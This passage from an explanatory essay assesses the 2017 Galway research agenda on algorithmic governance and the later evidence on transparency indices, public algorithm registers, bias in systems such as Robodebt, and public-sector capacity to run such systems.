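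The other three barriers in this group are about the conditions in which governments adopt such systems. Participants thought that bureaucracies are already complex, information technology can make them more so, and some laws add to the secrecy. One proposed study would compare how people in a regulatory system think its software works with what the software really does. Another would examine how judges and lawyers have described algorithmic systems in past privacy cases.

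On commercial interests, participants noted that firms may be reluctant to slow down to make sure their products are effective. They suggested analysing e-government policy documents alongside suppliers' brochures and websites. This would show what each side says it values, though the contracts would probably show more about whose interests prevailed. They also wanted cost-benefit studies of collecting more data, and studies of "privacy by design", the practice of building privacy protection into a system from the start.

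The privacy questions concern what people know about how their data is used and whether consent procedures protect them. Participants proposed surveys, laboratory studies and comparisons of consent standards in different areas of law. The legal comparisons are particularly relevant to the welfare office, because a claimant who needs the money can hardly refuse to hand over her records, even if a survey finds that she understands the consent form perfectly.

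The agenda has only one question on interdisciplinarity, which is how to make collaboration work. Participants thought that the separation between developers and experts in the relevant field leads to systems that do not meet legal and ethical requirements. They proposed studying existing collaborations, reviewing what students in each discipline learn, and setting up new networks of researchers.

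### What the proposed methods can establish

Danaher and colleagues include a chart of how often each research method came up. Case studies have the most mentions, with 33, followed by surveys with 31 and interviews with 29. Together these three make up about 53% of the 175 mentions. Experiments have 8 mentions, and ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time observing a group, has 6. Case studies appear only about fifteen times in the table, so the chart probably counts suggestions from before the team condensed them.

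The three leading methods suit many of the questions. A survey can measure what share of claimants know they have a fraud score. Interviews can show whether investigators treat a high score as proof, and a case study can trace how the office came to buy the system and why nobody noticed its errors.

It is much harder to establish with these methods whether the system causes harm overall. Suppose a case study finds 300 people who wrongly lost their benefits in the system's first year. If officials working without the software had wrongly cut off 500 people the year before, the system may have reduced harm overall, despite the serious harm to those 300. Danaher warned in his IEET post that anecdotes can neither prove nor disprove an algorithm's accuracy. Kitchin adds that findings from one or a few encounters with an algorithm do not apply to all cases. He recommends comparative case studies,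 or a series of experiments with the same algorithm under different conditions.

For a convincing study, the welfare office might introduce the software in randomly chosen districts first and compare wrongful decisions there with those in districts still waiting for it. The office could also investigate a random sample of low-scoring claims to find out how much fraud the system misses. The agenda doesn't rule out such designs, and one proposal mentions experiments on the ethical consequences of systems such as predictive policing. But a researcher who followed the most popular suggestions would learn more about how people experience and understand these systems than about their effects.

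The popular methods may still be the best choice for studying some kinds of harm. Narayanan argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely related to what happens to people, and that researchers need to use social science methods to study the organisation around it. For instance, he considers it demeaning for job applicants to have to perform for an automated assessor. A randomised trial that counted only wrong decisions would miss this, but interviews might reveal it quickly.

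### How comprehensive the agenda is

Danaher and colleagues call the result "the most comprehensive mapping of the research agenda to date". It does cover more institutions and skills than the two frameworks they discuss. Zarsky's taxonomy, in *The Trouble with Algorithmic Decisions*, is about what can be wrong with the decisions, while the workshop participants also considered the officials who buy the software and the lawyers who might challenge it. Kitchin had already recommended studying procurement and legal frameworks, but mainly to understand algorithms, whereas the participants treated officials' and lawyers' competence as a problem in its own right.

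But the table leaves out some of what the earlier frameworks contained. Although one of Zarsky's two branches is about efficiency, none of the 48 questions is about whether an algorithmic system makes accurate predictions, achieves its policy goal or does better than the officials it replaces, which is surprising in an agenda for *effective* governance. The table also has no questions about unfair transfers of wealth or arbitrary differences in how people with similar records are treated, unless one counts the general questions about fairness and bias.

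The agenda also has gaps in its methods. The table includes versions of four of Kitchin's six approaches, but it does not propose reverse engineering or having researchers write code themselves. Reverse engineering is a serious omission because it is one of the few ways to investigate a system whose owner will not cooperate. The agenda was probably the broadest list of its kind in 2017, but a researcher would still have needed the two earlier articles.

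The totals are also a poor measure of coverage. Several of the 65 proposals are for activities rather than studies, such as raising awareness through video games and comics, writing a charter of algorithmic ethics and setting up research networks. The questions vary widely in scope. "How are algorithms coded?" could occupy a whole discipline, while a single doctoral student could count the appeals to techno-utopian ideals in one parliament. Because nobody ranked the questions, the table does not show which need to be answered first. For example, researchers have to define competence before they can measure whether officials are competent.

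## How has the agenda been used, and what has later research found?

By July 2026, other publications had cited the article 244 times, according to its University of Galway page, which uses data from the citation database Scopus. That is a little under 30 citations a year. The total does not show how those publications used the article. A researcher might have carried out one of the 65 proposals, repeated the workshop with a different group, as Danaher and colleagues invited others to do, or cited the article only as a reference for the phrase "algorithmic governance".

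Gritsenko and Wood (2022), in *Algorithmic governance: A modes of governance approach*, use the article mainly as background. They cite it as an overview of the literature, to place the subject where digitalisation, the growth of data and governance through technology meet, and to describe the characteristics of Big Data systems. These points come from the article's review of earlier work, not its table of questions. The review includes the analyst Doug Laney's "three Vs" of volume, velocity and variety.

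Gritsenko and Wood argue that algorithms shift governance towards design, in which those in charge exercise power in advance by arranging the choices open to people. They examine speeding, disinformation and the sharing economy, and conclude that algorithms make governance more efficient but reduce the discretion of those who govern. Their work would fit under the table's very broad question of how governments use algorithms, but it starts from political scientists' theories of governance. One article is weak evidence about the other 243, but the citation total alone does not show that many researchers have followed the agenda.

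### An agenda drawn from published studies

Zuiderwijk, Chen and Salem (2021), in *Implications of the use of artificial intelligence in public governance*, produced a research agenda by reviewing published studies instead of holding a workshop. They searched three databases, found 85 separate studies, and kept the 26 that were relevant and good enough. Each author looked for patterns in the extracted information. They then discussed and prioritised the patterns together, and one drafted the recommendations.

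Of the 26 studies that Zuiderwijk and colleagues reviewed, 16 used literature reviews, 21 were purely qualitative, and only four mentioned a theory. Several of their agenda's eight recommendations about how to do research address these weaknesses. They call for more empirical and quantitative work, studies of particular kinds of AI rather than AI in general, and open data. Another seven recommendations cover what to study, including how governments should manage the risks of AI, explain their plans to the public, and measure how well their systems perform.

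They also sorted the challenges of using AI in government into eight categories, most of which have a counterpart on the Galway list.

| Challenge in the 2021 review | Example | Closest Galway barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Poor or biased data | None |
| Organisation and management | No strategy for developing AI | Capacity among public servants |
| Skills | Too few experts | Capacity among public servants |
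| Interpretation | Officials cannot explain a system to citizens | Opacity |
| Ethics and legitimacy | Discrimination, loss of privacy | Ethical awareness, individual rights, privacy |
| Politics, law and policy | Unclear responsibility for decisions | Capacity among lawyers, legal complexity |
| Society | Unrealistic expectations of AI | Techno-utopianism |
| Economy | Job losses, cost of infrastructure | None |

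Zuiderwijk and colleagues do not cite the Galway article, and their search was unlikely to find it. They searched titles and keywords for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", but not "algorithm". They argue that their search would still have found studies of algorithms, and that any study without AI terms was probably published before 2010, when their search period began. The Galway article is a counterexample, since it appeared in 2017 with none of their AI terms in its title or keywords. Because they probably did not use the article, the overlap is some evidence that the workshop's categories did not just reflect the interests of fifteen people, although both groups drew on the same wider debate.

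The 2021 agenda is better on effectiveness. Zuiderwijk and colleagues want researchers to find out how to measure the performance and impact of government systems, which is missing from the workshop's 48 questions. They also criticise the field's dependence on qualitative methods such as case studies, the most popular method at the Galway workshop. But their recommendations are less practical. Someone told to investigate best practice in managing risk would still have to choose a question and a method, whereas the Galway table at least suggests both. Their agenda also comes from a literature review, which limits it to problems that somebody has already written about.

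### Measuring transparency

Later researchers have produced evidence on several of the Galway workshop's questions, including whether algorithmic transparency is measurable. They may not have taken these questions from the workshop, since there were many other reasons to study them.

The closest thing to the transparency index that one participant proposed is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023. It covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The workshop's list does not mention models of this kind. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. Each indicator specifies what a company has to disclose, such as its top five sources of licensed training data. The team asked the companies to report on their own practices,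 and gathered the information itself for the six that did not.

The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. This matters to buyers because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being equally good at the job.

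The index is less reliable as a record of change. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, but the method changed both times. In 2024 the team started asking companies for reports, in which they disclosed previously private information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the team revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, also mentions the new criteria when it reports the fall. Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it is hard to tell how much of that is due to Meta disclosing less and how much to the new indicators.

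Wan and colleagues also found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports. The score therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into answering the index team. A government index would probably have the same problem, since an agency with a large communications department could score higher than a small one that was equally open.

Governments do have something similar in public registers of algorithms, which list the systems that public bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, more than four years after the workshop, whose participants had not proposed one. The United Kingdom's central government has had to record its systems on a standard form since 2024 (Hess-Rheingans, Hart and colleagues, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*). The Dutch government's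 Algorithm Register listed 1,381 entries in May 2026. But the number of entries is a poor guide to how much governments use algorithms, because some systems are used more widely than others. One Dutch entry is for a model that helps inspectors choose which inland vessels to check, while another is for a system that about 80 municipalities use when assessing benefit applications.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) is the largest comparison of registers. Das and Guha collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries and matched the registers' different forms to 23 common fields. They could then tell whether information was missing because the form had no field for it or because public bodies had left the field blank. Most forms had fields for the same basic description of a system. Few had fields for appeals,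 risks, the legal basis or outside evaluation, and longer forms often had many blanks. Where two sources covered the same country, their lists of systems only partly overlapped.

A claimant at the welfare office might therefore find the fraud-scoring system in a register, learn what it is for, and still not know how to challenge her score. If Volkov is right that opacity matters because it leads to violations of people's rights, missing information about appeals is more serious than missing technical detail.

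Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, turned a proposal for a German national register into a checklist and used it to audit two existing German platforms. They found the largest gaps in the documentation of training data and in risk assessments. Their checklist is public, so other researchers can repeat the audit elsewhere more easily than they could repeat an index that takes a team a year to compile.

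Peljto and colleagues also review earlier research on registers, much of it discouraging. Nieuwenhuizen found in 2024 that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs told her that the information was of limited use. Cath and Jansen showed in 2022 that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial systems and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. A city could get an excellent transparency score by filling in every field for its parking system, even if it kept its fraud system off the register.

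Registers may still do some good inside government. Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in an entry, which she called a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", made civil servants think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks.

The answer to the workshop's question is that researchers can measure disclosure fairly well if they keep the criteria stable and know which systems are missing. But neither the company index nor these comparisons of registers measures whether affected people understand a system.

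### How bias gets into public systems

The participants also asked how inequality and bias become part of algorithmic governance. A University of Twente review, *Conditions of benefits and risks when algorithmic technology is implemented* (2026), covers 157 works on two of the most disputed uses, policing and fraud detection. It found that social scientists, particularly in public administration, focus on the risks, while engineers focus on the potential benefits. Counting papers for and against such systems would therefore mostly show which disciplines had published more.

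The review instead identifies conditions that make harm or benefit more likely. Harm is more likely, for example, when a system is designed around a model of threat, which in the welfare office might mean treating every claimant as a suspect from the start. A system is more likely to be beneficial if, among other things, it fits legal and policy objectives. The review combines these conditions in a framework with three interacting parts: the quality of the technical system, how people and technology interact, and the institutional context. On this view, better data alone would not make the welfare office fair. Its scores could be accurate on average and still lead to unfair decisions if investigators treated a high score as proof.

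The divide between engineers and social scientists also supports the workshop's concern about interdisciplinarity, and the review calls for data scientists and social scientists to work together more closely.

Even simple technology can produce biased results. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which sought to recover supposed welfare overpayments, estimated people's income by averaging it over time. Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025) note in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* that such simplistic averaging systematically overestimated casual workers' earnings.

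Suppose a waiter earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. His tax record shows $13,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives $500 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden $6,500 in income while on benefits. The same calculation would be correct for someone with a steady wage.

This error comes from assuming that people earn the same amount every fortnight, which is least true of people in insecure work. It can happen without a prejudiced programmer, faulty data or machine learning. The waiter's tax record is correct, and anybody could understand the rule. Rules learned from data were part of the reason for the Galway workshop, but simple rules written by people can also do a lot of damage.

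According to Gagua and colleagues, Australia had no legal framework for systems like Robodebt, and the authorities responded only after a public backlash. By then the scheme had caused financial hardship. Because Robodebt is famous for failing so badly, we cannot use it to judge how common such errors are.

A public register might not reveal a similar scheme in future. The European Union's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk AI systems, but the Act's definition of AI may not cover simple rule-based automation. Peljto and colleagues point out that some fixed-rule systems that score people or decide who is eligible for a service could then be missing from the EU database and from any national register that uses the same definition. The public also cannot see the database's entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

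### Whether public bodies can run the systems

The review by Gagua and colleagues also provides the most relevant evidence on the capacity of public servants, a major concern in Galway. They searched for empirical studies of how public bodies put principles such as fairness and accountability into practice, and narrowed 1,301 documents to 21 studies. In each, they identified the setting, what the organisation did, the process this triggered and the outcome.

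The 21 studies contained 75 interventions, such as audits, training courses and ethics boards. The reviewers coded staff capacity and literacy as part of the setting 33 times, more often than any other factor, followed by organisational structures and roles at 23. They coded greater transparency as an intended outcome 26 times and accountability 14 times. They coded failures of accountability as an unintended outcome 28 times.

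These figures support the workshop's emphasis on capacity, but they do not measure the share of public bodies that lack it. They count how often a factor came up in 21 studies, nine of them from Scandinavia, and the reviewers often had to infer cause and effect. The figures also concern organisations' staff, so they do not show whether politicians are as weak at mathematics as some participants feared.

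Capacity also affected fairness. In five cases, organisations with limited capacity changed a model's design or how they handled data. One change made data anonymous, as intended, and the other four led to unfairness. One organisation took a model built for finance and used it in healthcare without adapting it.

Training, the obvious remedy, had mixed results. In organisations with low literacy and high staff turnover, it helped people interpret what the systems produced. In other cases, it made staff rely on the system more and oversee it less effectively. Gagua and colleagues think the latter happened when training was not adapted to local conditions. For example, a course for the welfare office's investigators might teach them what a fraud score means but not when it is likely to be wrong. The Galway list names ignorance as the barrier but does not include the possibility that training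 could make oversight worse.

Explanations of how a system works had similar problems. In Finland, municipal staff helped build trust by adapting these explanations for different audiences, but staff without technical training or organisational support could not put them to use. This is another reason not to assume that an agency with a high transparency score is easy to hold to account.

Staff also need the authority to act on what they know. The ethics board of AuroraAI, a Finnish government AI programme, brought several disciplines together and supported the use of anonymised data, but it had limited influence because it was set up late. Audits improved accountability where regulation and organisational capacity were strong, though they added to the workload. In a more fragmented organisation, an audit made the system look more open to outsiders but did not make anyone answerable for it.

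In many cases, technical teams decided what an audit or impact assessment would cover. Gagua and colleagues suggest the term "code-level bureaucracy" for the result, in which developers make choices through the code and the model's settings that once belonged to officials. This is close to the loss of discretion that Gritsenko and Wood describe. For example, an investigator at the welfare office might understand why a score is wrong but have no power to change the threshold that stopped the payment.

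The Galway participants had noticed this problem. According to the article's text, they wanted researchers to study who gets decision-making authority in the public sector, but that question is not in the final table.
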